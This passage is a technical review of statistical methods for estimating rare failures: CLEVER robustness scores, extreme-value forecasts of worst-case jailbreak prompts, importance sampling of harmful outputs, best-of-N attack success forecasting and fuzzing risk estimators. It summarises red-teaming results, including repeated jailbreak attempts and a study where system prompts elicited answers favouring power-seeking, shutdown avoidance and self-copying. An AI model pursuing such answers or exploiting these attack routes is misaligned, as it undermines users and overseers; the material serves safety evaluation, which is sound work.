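2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 batch maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, the extreme value limit with a finite endpoint, to these maxima by maximum likelihood. Its distribution function is
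$$G(y) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{s}\right) \quad \text{for } y < a$$
4. Take the fitted location parameter $a$, where the distribution ends, as the estimate of $L$.
5. Divide the margin by this estimate, and cap the result at $R$.

The shape parameter $s$ corresponds to the edge exponent. To estimate the distance to the nearest wrong class, the tester repeats the procedure for each wrong class $j$ and takes the smallest result. Each class requires computing 512,000 gradients, which takes about 42 minutes for the image classifier ResNet-50 on the graphics card that Weng and colleagues used. They found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

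### Dividing by an estimate that is too low

Suppose the margin is 2 and the true largest gradient is 10, so the guaranteed distance is 2/10 = 0.2. If the sampled gradients give an estimate of 8, the calculated distance is 2/8 = 0.25. The classifier could then fail at a distance of 0.22, which the tester would have declared safe. Underestimating the largest gradient overestimates the safe distance because the margin is divided by that gradient.

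Even an unbiased estimate of the endpoint would give a biased estimate of the distance. If the true endpoint were 10 and the estimate were equally likely to be 8 or 12, the estimated distances would be 0.25 and 0.167, which average 0.208 instead of the correct 0.2. A cautious tester would divide by an upper confidence limit for $L$, but that limit still depends on assumptions about the tail.

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, measured how large these errors can be. They calculated the exact largest gradient for small networks of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. One network had 60 hidden neurons and distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, and another used synthetic data. The table converts the average errors they found in the largest gradient into errors in the distance.

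| Method | MNIST: gradient | MNIST: distance | Synthetic: gradient | Synthetic: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | −42% | +72% | −33% | +49% |
| CLEVER | −37% | +59% | +28% | −22% |
| Fast-Lip, a proven upper bound | +63% | −39% | +388% | −80% |

On MNIST, the extreme value fit recovered little of the shortfall, although CLEVER ran about 60 times as long as the simple sampling. On the synthetic data, its estimate was too high, which is the safe direction, but a tester without the exact answer could not have known whether it was too high or too low. Fast-Lip always errs on the safe side, but its distances may be far too short.

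A CLEVER score can be below the true distance even when the gradient estimate is too low, because the formula assumes that the margin falls at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary, which seldom happens. On the two-layer network with an exact distance of 0.0777, the average CLEVER score was 0.0428. This conservative assumption can offset an underestimate of $L$, but nobody knows by how much for a particular image.

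### Results on eleven networks

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on four MNIST networks, four CIFAR-10 networks and three large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. They first checked whether the batch maxima fitted a reverse Weibull distribution. In every setting, a standard test at the 5% level did not reject the fit for at least 93% of the images, and for most networks the figure was close to 100%.

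This is weaker support than it sounds. The test's usual thresholds assume a distribution chosen in advance, but here the curve was fitted to the same maxima used to test it, which makes passing easier. Weng and colleagues also prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient's length takes only finitely many values. The same is true of deeper ReLU networks, because they too consist of finitely many linear pieces. The gradient's length therefore has no smooth tail for the theory to extend. The largest sampled value is exact if a sample lands on the steepest piece; otherwise, the samples give little information about how steep that piece is.

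They then compared the scores with the size of the changes the two attacks needed. If CLEVER were a true lower bound, no score could exceed the size of a successful attack. The averages below are Euclidean distances to a chosen wrong class, either a random one or the runner-up.

| Network | Wrong class | Carlini–Wagner attack | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, seven layers | random | 2.005 | 1.227 |
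| MNIST, seven layers with bounded ReLU | random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | random | 0.372 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| ResNet-50 | random | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| Inception-v3 | random | 0.595 | 0.466 |

Most scores were below the attack's distance, as intended. But in five of the 33 combinations of network and wrong class, the average score was above it, so the score must have been too high for at least some images. On Inception-v3, 15–25% of individual scores exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distance, compared with at most 4% on the other two ImageNet networks. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. The true share of scores that are too high may be larger, since an attack's distance is usually greater than the distance to the nearest failure.

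Bounded ReLU, a defence that caps each neuron's output, gave the most misleading result. It raised the MNIST network's score from 1.227 to 2.565, which Weng and colleagues took as a sign of greater robustness, but the attack then succeeded with a slightly smaller change to the input than before. A neuron's gradient is zero once its output reaches the cap, so random samples may have missed the steep parts of the network.

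Weng and colleagues also suggest that a large gap between the score and an attack's distance may mean that a stronger attack exists but hasn't been found. On the two-layer network for which the exact distance is known, the gap was 0.0378. 92% of that was because the score was below the exact distance, so a better attack could have closed only the remaining 8%.

### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which CLEVER fails completely. Take an ordinary network that small changes can easily fool, and round every pixel to one of a fixed number of levels before the network receives it:

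$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

With $c = 255$, the rounding is about as fine as that of a normal digital image, so the network works as before and is about as easy to fool. But $h$ is a staircase function, flat everywhere except at its jumps, and a random image almost surely lands on a flat part for every pixel. All 512,000 sampled gradients are then zero, so the margin appears constant and the formula gives the highest possible score, $R$.

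CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The largest gradient is then finite, as the theory requires, but the ramps can be arbitrarily narrow. For an input with a single coordinate, if the ramps take up a billionth of each step, the chance that any of 512,000 samples lands on one is about 0.05%. If all the samples miss the ramps, no endpoint formula can correct the estimate, because the sampled values contain no information about the steep gradients.

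Goodfellow summed this up as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The problem can also arise unintentionally, because computers round numbers and a gradient that is small but not zero in theory may become exactly zero in practice. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a tester who gets a high score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the calculation failed.

### What the reply repairs

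Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they intended the score for developers who know how their network processes its input and can therefore work around the staircase. Since $h(x)$ is close to $x$, the developer runs the image through the staircase as usual but calculates the gradient without it, using the original network's gradient at $h(x)$.

They tested the substitute gradient on DenseNet, a 121-layer ImageNet network, with two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients. For random wrong classes, the average score was 0.356 without preprocessing, 0.262 when they reduced each colour from 8 bits to 3, and 0.278 with JPEG compression. The attack needed a perturbation of size 0.528. The preprocessing no longer raised the score, so the substitute gradient fixes the problem that Goodfellow described.

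The substitute does not turn the score into a bound. With 3-bit colour, raising a pixel from level 31 to level 32 moves the rounded value from 0 to 32, so a small change to the image can become a much larger change in the rounded input the network receives. Even the exact largest gradient of that network would therefore not guarantee the calculated distance. The substitute also helps only if the developer knows which part of the model hides the gradient. Training might produce narrow steep regions anywhere in a network, and random samples would still miss them.

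The second part of the reply is a score that also uses curvature, meaning how fast the gradient itself changes. If $\gamma$ is the margin at the original image, $b$ the gradient's length there and $a$ the largest curvature in the ball, the guaranteed distance is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a},\; R\right)$$

Only $a$ needs estimating, since $\gamma$ and $b$ can be calculated directly. With $\gamma = 2$, $b = 6$ and $a = 20$, the distance is 0.239. If the estimate of $a$ is 20% too low, at 16, the distance rises to 0.25, which is about 5% too large, whereas a 20% underestimate of $L$ made the first-order distance 25% too large. The bias is still unsafe because it overstates the distance, and samples can miss a small region of high curvature just as they can miss a steep one. The method also requires smooth networks, which excludes those with ReLUs.

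On a smooth seven-layer CIFAR network, the second-order score was the higher of the two for 82% of images when the wrong class was the runner-up, but for only 24% when it was random. Weng and colleagues' results remedied Goodfellow's concern about known preprocessing, but not the broader objection that a sampled maximum cannot certify anything. They nevertheless concluded that their results had remedied his concerns.

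### CLEVER in recent work

Later researchers mostly treat CLEVER as a useful estimate without a guarantee. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, describes methods of this kind as scalable and often tight, but notes that they "do not provide formal certificates". However, *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) mentions CLEVER as an example of work that seeks tighter upper bounds on the largest gradient, although CLEVER's estimate of that gradient can fall below the true value.

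Methods that provide a guarantee keep the division but replace the estimate with a proven upper bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) calculates such a bound $L$ on how fast the whole list of class scores can change near an image, and certifies a distance of

$$r = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is needed because the difference between two scores can change up to $\sqrt{2}$ times as fast as the full list of scores. An error in $L$ can now only make the distance too short. The certified distances were on average 6.14 times as long as those from a trivial bound on $L$.

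The rounding that Goodfellow discusses also affects formal verification, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic while networks run with rounded numbers. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues checked the tools' claimed failures by running the network in a fixed software environment. A tool still received full points if the output missed the failure criterion by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers did not use that result to penalise another tool that had claimed a proof of safety. They acknowledge that whether an input extremely close to the boundary counts as a failure may depend on the numerical details of how the network runs.

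## Forecasting the worst prompt beyond the number tested

CLEVER extrapolates from the steepest gradients sampled around one image. Developers can apply similar statistics to a set of tested prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be when users send far more of them.

Suppose a tester measures the elicitation probability of 1,000 prompts, and users later send 99,000 more from the same distribution. Each of the 100,000 prompts is equally likely to be the worst, so there is a 1% chance that the worst one was in the test. In the other 99% of cases, the highest elicitation probability in the test is lower than the highest in deployment. This inward bias occurs even when the test prompts represent the deployment prompts perfectly.

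### A straight line through the ten worst prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst prompt by extending a line through the worst ones in the test. A line fitted directly to elicitation probabilities could rise above 1, so they first convert each probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 0.01% gives a score of −2.22, 10% gives −0.83 and 90% gives 2.25.

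They then assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel type of extreme value limit. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, its logarithm then falls in a straight line at high scores:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Here $a$ is negative. The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, it sets $S$ to $1/n$, solves for the score and converts the result back into a probability:

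$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = \exp\!\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right)$$

In an invented test of 1,000 prompts, suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 0.01% for the tenth-worst prompt and 1% for the worst. Then $a = -3.32$ and $b = -11.98$, and the line gives these values:

| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
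| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −0.83 | 10% |
| 100,000 | −0.14 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 56% |

In this example, the worst prompt's forecast failure probability rises to its square root with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in the test fails once in 100 responses, but the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to fail about once in three.

The straight line is equivalent to a power law in which $S$ is proportional to $(-\log p)^{3.32}$. When $p$ is close to 1, $-\log p$ is nearly equal to $1-p$. The method therefore fixes the endpoint of the elicitation probabilities at 1 and estimates only the edge exponent, 3.32. This avoids having to estimate the endpoint, which is difficult, but the forecast then always approaches 100% as the number of prompts grows. If safety training had kept every possible prompt below 5%, the method would still forecast prompts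 that fail most of the time.

Ten scores also give only a rough estimate of the slope. Even if the tail is exactly straight, an efficient estimate from ten values is typically off by about a third. If the line still passes through 1% at 1,000 prompts, an error of that size moves the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 32% down to 16% or up to 48%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 requests for dangerous information and had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each. They ran the prompts on two Claude models and their two base models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. They divided the prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast with the highest probability in the deployment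 set.

The forecasts had a mean error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. The comparison method, a log-normal fit, had a mean error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. This method fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast for extreme ones.

| Test prompts | Deployment prompts | Log error, line through ten scores | Log error, log-normal fit |
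|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

With 100 test prompts and 10,000 in deployment, the line did no better than the log-normal fit, perhaps because the ten worst of 100 prompts are not extreme enough to show the shape of the tail. The figures for 90,000 are noisier than the others because 100,000 prompts allow only one split of that size.

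An error of a factor of 50 matters less when the probabilities are tiny, as many of these were. The difference between $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-18}$ has no practical consequence, but it adds 2 to the log error. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The line underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method. However, the line forecasts the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and the worst of $n$ prompts lies above that level about 63% of the time, because $1-(1-1/n)^n \approx 0.63$. Even a perfect line would therefore underestimate in about 63% of cases. At 34%, the fitted lines tend to overestimate, which is safer.

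The line's advantage over the log-normal fit was much larger when Jones and colleagues forecast how many prompts would exceed an elicitation probability, such as 50%, that few or no test prompts had reached. The mean log error was 0.80 for the line, a factor of about 6, and 3.66 for the log-normal fit, a factor of about 4,500.

They also tested how system prompts affect a model's choices. They wrote roughly 100,000 of them, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The mean log error was 0.06 for the line and 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28. For scores that combined ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

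The most realistic test sampled 100 or 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the key dangerous fact. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, while using the highest probability in the test was off by a factor of 3. This test had only 10,000 prompts per request, so it provides little evidence about deployments with millions.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which prompts happen to be in the test and that, in one application, the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. They give no error margins for individual forecasts. Their deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas widely used models receive billions of prompts. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, so the results don't cover users who change their prompts in response to the model.

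### Rare responses to one prompt

Failures can be rare because few prompts cause them or because each prompt rarely causes them. Suppose one model fails half the time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, while another fails once in 2,000 responses on every prompt. Both fail on 0.05% of responses. A developer could reduce the first model's failures by finding and blocking the bad prompts, but the second model has no prompts that are worse than the rest. Anyone who repeats any one prompt 2,000 times is likely to see the second model fail.

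*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured these rare responses by sending 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models. For each request, it compared the response each model gives when it always picks the most likely next token with 10,000 random responses.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
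|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many responses, even an accurate judge can create false failures. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would find a failure for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. But the judge found failures for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo, and a uniform error rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have produced more. If the judge is equally accurate on the other models, most of the failures on the two Llama models and Qwen are real.

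Drawing 10,000 responses for every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They change the model's internal activations to make it refuse less often, sample from this altered model and weight each response by how likely the original model was to give it. With $k$ sampled responses $y_i$, the estimate for a prompt is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(y_i)\,\frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(y_i)}$$

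where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose 300 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the original model is on average 3,000 times less likely to give them. The estimate is then 300/3,000 divided by 1,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 1,000 times would have produced no failure at all about 90% of the time.

The estimates largely agreed with those from direct sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. But the comparison left out prompts with no failure in 10,000 direct samples, so it did not test the method on the rarest failures. Some published estimates are as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too low to verify by direct sampling.

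Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make the requests more effective. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This is easier than forecasting a deployment, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and, after a random split, would mostly contain rewordings of the same requests.

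### Repeated attempts at the same request

An attacker often needs only one success and can keep trying. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present SABER, a method that uses a small number of attempts per harmful request to forecast the share of requests that will succeed at least once in many attempts. Each attempt uses a newly generated attack prompt, so the success probability applies to the request rather than to one wording of it.

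A simple forecast would treat the success rate observed in 100 attempts as each request's true probability. Requests with no successes would then have no chance of ever succeeding, and those with even one would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. The forecast for 1,000 attempts would therefore be about the same as the share of requests that had already succeeded within 100.

SABER assumes that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Their edge exponent at zero, $\alpha$, describes how densely the hardest requests cluster near zero probability. If $A_n$ is the share of requests that succeed within $n$ attempts, the forecast for $N$ attempts is

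$$A_N \approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the forecast is 80% for 1,000 attempts and 90% for 10,000.

Feng and colleagues tested 159 requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000, with a mean error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the simple forecast. But its forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, by up to 6 points.

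Which attack is more dangerous can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitalization worked less often on the first try than adding a specially generated ending to the prompt, but it had overtaken that attack by 15 attempts.

These tests extended the number of attempts only tenfold, and more than 70% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts in every combination. The beta distribution gives every request a success probability above zero, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. If a model would never answer some of the requests, SABER would eventually overestimate the risk.

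### Extrapolating from a model altered to fail more often

Importance sampling can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, instead measure how fast the failure rate changes as they alter a model, and extrapolate back to the original model's rate.

They start with two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after it. At each step in a response, the two versions give different probabilities to the possible next tokens. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse this difference and amplify it:

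$$\log p_\lambda(u) = \log p_{\text{before}}(u) + \lambda\big(\log p_{\text{before}}(u) - \log p_{\text{after}}(u)\big) - \log Z$$

Here $u$ is a possible next token and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\lambda$ to −1 gives the safety-trained model, setting it to 0 gives the earlier version, and higher values give models that fail more often. In the experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate rose almost linearly with $\lambda$ until failures became common.

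One batch of responses at a single value of $\lambda$ gives both a point on the line and the line's slope. The failure rate in the batch gives the point. The slope is the average, over the failing responses, of how fast each response's log-probability rises with $\lambda$.

In one coding task, 124 of 1,024 responses (12%) failed at $\lambda = 4.5$. Suppose the failure rate falls by a factor of 4.5 for each unit of $\lambda$. The safety-trained model is 5.5 units away, so its estimated failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope of the log failure rate would change this estimate by a factor of 2.3.

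In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. On short pieces of code, where each failure takes essentially one form, importance sampling was slightly more accurate but needed about four times as many judged responses.

Importance sampling sometimes did very badly on longer code, which can fail in several ways. In one case, none of the original model's failing programs appeared among the altered model's failures, and the importance-sampling estimates were more than 60 times too low. Extrapolation was only 31% too high in that case, but it made large errors in others, including one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high.

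A developer can use this method only with full access to both versions of the model. The evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, on short coding tasks. Every test case had at least five failures in the direct count, so nobody has checked whether the line stays straight at much lower rates.

### Rare prompts without a failing example

A tester can combine the methods for rare responses with the search for rare prompts, but may not know any prompt that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025) studies a simple version of this problem. Prompts come from a precisely defined distribution, the model always picks its most likely next token, and the task is to estimate how often it picks a particular token.

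Their importance-sampling methods search for prompts that produce the token and then correct for having searched. Activation extrapolation needs no such prompt. It works with the model's logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token. The slides *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* describe one version:

1. Run $n$ random prompts and record the logits for each.
2. Choose an important direction in the space of logits, and split each prompt's logits into a part along that direction and a remainder.
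3. Combine every part along the direction with every remainder, including those from different prompts.
4. Count the share of these $n^2$ combinations in which the target token has the highest logit.

With 1,000 prompts there are a million combinations of the two parts, so the method can estimate a probability of about one in a million even if no prompt produced the token. But it assumes the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that they may not be, and that the method tends to overestimate rare events when they aren't.

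In Wu and Hilton's experiments on small language models, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation. However, a failure contributes to the importance sampling estimate only if the search can find it. *Estimating tail risk in neural networks* gives this as a reason to develop methods that do not need to find a failing input, since they could detect a broader range of catastrophic behaviour.

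### When counting beats extrapolation

In *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Winter Simulation Conference, 2025), Ahn, Juneja and colleagues are much less optimistic about extrapolating from limited data. They compare extreme value methods with counting how often a random quantity exceeds a threshold. Counting takes about $480/p$ draws to estimate a probability $p$ to within 10% with 95% confidence, or about 480 million draws for a probability of one in a million.

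They then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard extreme value model for the part of a distribution above a threshold. For probabilities of about one in a million or higher, this needed more draws than counting, even when the data came from such a distribution. With data from a slightly different distribution, the estimate of a one-in-a-million probability was still off by more than 10% after over a billion draws.

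These sample sizes do not apply directly to the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. Ahn and colleagues study heavy-tailed quantities of the Fréchet type, which have no upper limit, while elicitation probabilities cannot exceed 1, and Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel tail for their scores. Ahn and colleagues also require an error below 10%, whereas a forecast of the worst prompt is useful if it gets the right power of ten. A tester with 1,000 prompts also cannot use counting instead to estimate the worst prompt in 100,000.

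The straight line in Jones and colleagues' method corresponds to an exponential tail. If the tail really is exponential, extrapolating it is much easier. For data that are exponential throughout, Ahn and colleagues' formula gives about 150,000 draws for a one-in-a-million probability, instead of 480 million.

Their warning about choosing the wrong distribution does apply. For a dataset with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, a normal distribution gives a probability of about 4 in a million of exceeding 16.3. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data gives about 1,000 times that probability. The estimates from Jones and colleagues' two methods differed just as widely on how many prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability. The researchers could tell which method was better only because they had 100,000 prompts to check against, which a developer forecasting a larger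 deployment would not have.

Ahn and colleagues also warn against relying on a 95% confidence level for catastrophic risks. If a cautious developer assumes that failure is certain in the remaining 5%, the overall risk comes to about 5%, even when the estimate is one in a million.

### A probability without a location

In the invented example, the forecast includes a prompt with a 32% elicitation probability but doesn't identify the prompt's content. It could be a strange role-play or an ordinary question in another language. Two models with the same distribution of elicitation probabilities would get the same forecast even if their failure regions had nothing in common. A developer can use the forecast to help decide whether to release a model or how closely to monitor it, but not to choose which prompts to block or to locate the failure boundary.

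The forecast also applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test. An attacker who searches for the worst prompt might find one that ordinary users would not send in a billion attempts. Conversely, Jones and colleagues point out that deliberate searches can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, try to estimate the probability of failure and find prompts that cause it. They start from random prompts, keep the fraction with the worst responses, create variations whose responses are at least as bad, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, and 30% of the final prompts cross the failure threshold, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.3$, or 0.03%. The final prompts also show what kinds of input cause the failure.

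Eshra and colleagues used this method to find prompts that made 12 models produce extremely long answers and some of those models produce repetitive ones, in some cases with only 200 queries. But the prompts look little like what people write, because they were strings of tokens chosen through random points in another model's embedding space. The estimates changed considerably when the researchers used a different model to generate the prompts, and they say the results do not estimate how often these failures occur in deployment.

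## Checking the sampling assumptions

The corrections for an estimated edge and their confidence levels depend on how the testers collected the failures. Both require independent draws from a distribution that reaches the true edge, correct labels, a model that behaves the same in use as it did under test, and a boundary that doesn't move. Red-teaming of language models violates all of these assumptions to some extent. The resulting estimate can be too far in or too far out, so a tester can't assume that the true edge lies further out.

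### Following up a success

Red-teamers who find a prompt that works usually try variations of it. This is a good way to collect failures, but the new ones carry little information about the rest of the failure region.

Suppose the gripper's first four drops occur at friction values up to 0.33, and the testers then run 36 more tests between 0.31 and 0.35. The gripper drops every object, with the highest drop at 0.345. With 40 failures, the correction for evenly spread failures adds a fortieth of the largest value, which gives an estimate of 0.354. The upper 95% bound falls from 0.70 to 0.37, below the true edge at 0.40. The bound is too low because the formula treats the 36 follow-up tests as independent chances to land near the edge, but the testers ran none of them above 0.35.

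The Good–Turing estimate of unseen failure types goes wrong in the same direction. Suppose 12 of 100 failing prompts each use a technique that appears in no other prompt, and the red-teamers then try one successful variation of each. Every technique has now appeared at least twice, so the estimate drops from 12% to zero, even though the variations provide no information about the techniques still missing.

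Choosing tests based on earlier results causes problems when a formula uses the number of failures or the gaps between them. Bisection also chooses tests this way at every step, but its bracket is still valid because it depends only on the outcomes at the two ends.

Independent draws could have come in any order, so a tester can check for independence by comparing early tests in a campaign with late ones. A rising failure rate or a run of nearly identical failures is a warning that the draws may not be independent. The simplest remedy is to set aside part of the budget for tests drawn at random in advance and calculate the bounds from those alone. For the gripper, that means using only the first four drops, which give a bound of 0.70.

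### What fuzzing campaigns show

The best measurements of this problem come from fuzzing, which tests software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A blackbox fuzzer randomly changes a fixed set of starting files, so its inputs are close to independent draws. A greybox fuzzer also tracks which parts of the program each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the starting files and later changes it too, much as a red-teamer builds on a prompt that worked.

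*STADS* (2018), a statistical framework by Marcel Böhme, treats the parts of a program as species and applies ecologists' methods for estimating the number of unseen species. It centers on the discovery probability, the chance that the next input does something no earlier input did. If a campaign has found no bugs, the discovery probability is an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals one. *STADS* reported good estimates even for a greybox fuzzer.

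Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the remaining risk of a greybox campaign. If an engineer stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level, the campaign might have to run orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk falls to that level. The researchers call the cause adaptive bias. The fuzzer keeps adding starting files that bring it closer to a particular bug, so its chance of finding that bug rises during the campaign. The early inputs therefore reflect a less capable search than the one now running.

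*Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) describes the experiments. The researchers modified LibFuzzer, a widely used greybox fuzzer, to calculate the true discovery probability, which they compared with the standard estimates. They also proved that adaptive bias shrinks as a campaign goes on, under assumptions they consider realistic. On logarithmic scales, the true discovery probability fell in a nearly straight line as the number of inputs grew. For most programs, a line fitted to the first 10,000 of a billion inputs explained more than 97% of the variation. The trend over time may therefore be a better basis for a forecast than a single count at the end.

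In 2024, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, turned this into a correction. Their method predicts how much new code a fuzzer will reach per 15 minutes later in a campaign:

1. Cut the record of the campaign into overlapping stretches, each short enough that the search changes little within it.
2. Shuffle the observations within each stretch, so that it resembles a blackbox campaign.
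3. Apply the standard estimator to the shuffled stretches.
4. Fit a straight line to the estimates on logarithmic scales and extend it.

They tested the new method on five programs, with 30 week-long campaigns for each. The standard extrapolation from ecology was too low on four of the five, and its error generally grew for predictions further ahead. For predictions 1.5 times as long as the campaign so far, the standard method's average log error ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 across the programs, compared with 0.07 to 0.9 for the new method. The new method did slightly worse on one program when the campaign had run for 50 hours or less. In a more practical test, predicting when the rate would drop below a chosen level, the new method was clearly better on three of the five programs.

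A red team could copy the method only if it kept a log of every attempt in order, including the unsuccessful ones.

### One input, many discoveries

Independence can also fail within a single test, because an input that enters an unexplored part of a program may reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. After 99 inputs, four pieces of code have been reached exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 0.04. The hundredth input takes a long new path, which raises the number of pieces reached exactly once to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

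Their remedy is to count the inputs that contain at least one piece seen only once, instead of counting the pieces. The example has three such inputs, so the estimate is 0.03. They tried this on eight real programs with a blackbox fuzzer, and the median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. For the database program SQLite, the discovery probability actually fell below one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The new estimate fell below that level after 7.2 minutes, and Good–Turing's did after almost six hours.

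The same counting rule suits red-teaming, where one long conversation may reveal five new techniques. The conversation should count once.

Dependence of this kind makes the estimate too high and adaptive search makes it too low, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel. Lee and Böhme used greybox campaigns to compare their approach with two estimators that Böhme and colleagues proposed in 2021. The figures below are averages over eight programs, calculated on a logarithmic scale.

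| Estimator for greybox fuzzing | Average error |
|---|---|
| Reset: counts only what has happened since the last new starting file | about 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local: makes a separate estimate for each starting file | about 70 times too high |
| Mean Local, counting inputs instead of pieces of code | about 33 times too high |

The Reset estimator was at least 100 times too low on every program. The paper's formula may explain much of this, because it divides the count from the latest stretch by the number of inputs in the whole campaign. If the latest stretch is a thousandth of the campaign, that alone makes the result a thousand times smaller.

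The usual error measures hide severe underestimation. An estimate that is too low can never have a relative error above 1. Reset's average relative error was below 1 on all eight programs, whereas Mean Local's was between 17 and 7,365, so Reset looks like the better estimator by this measure. A logarithmic scale is better for comparing estimators of a small risk.

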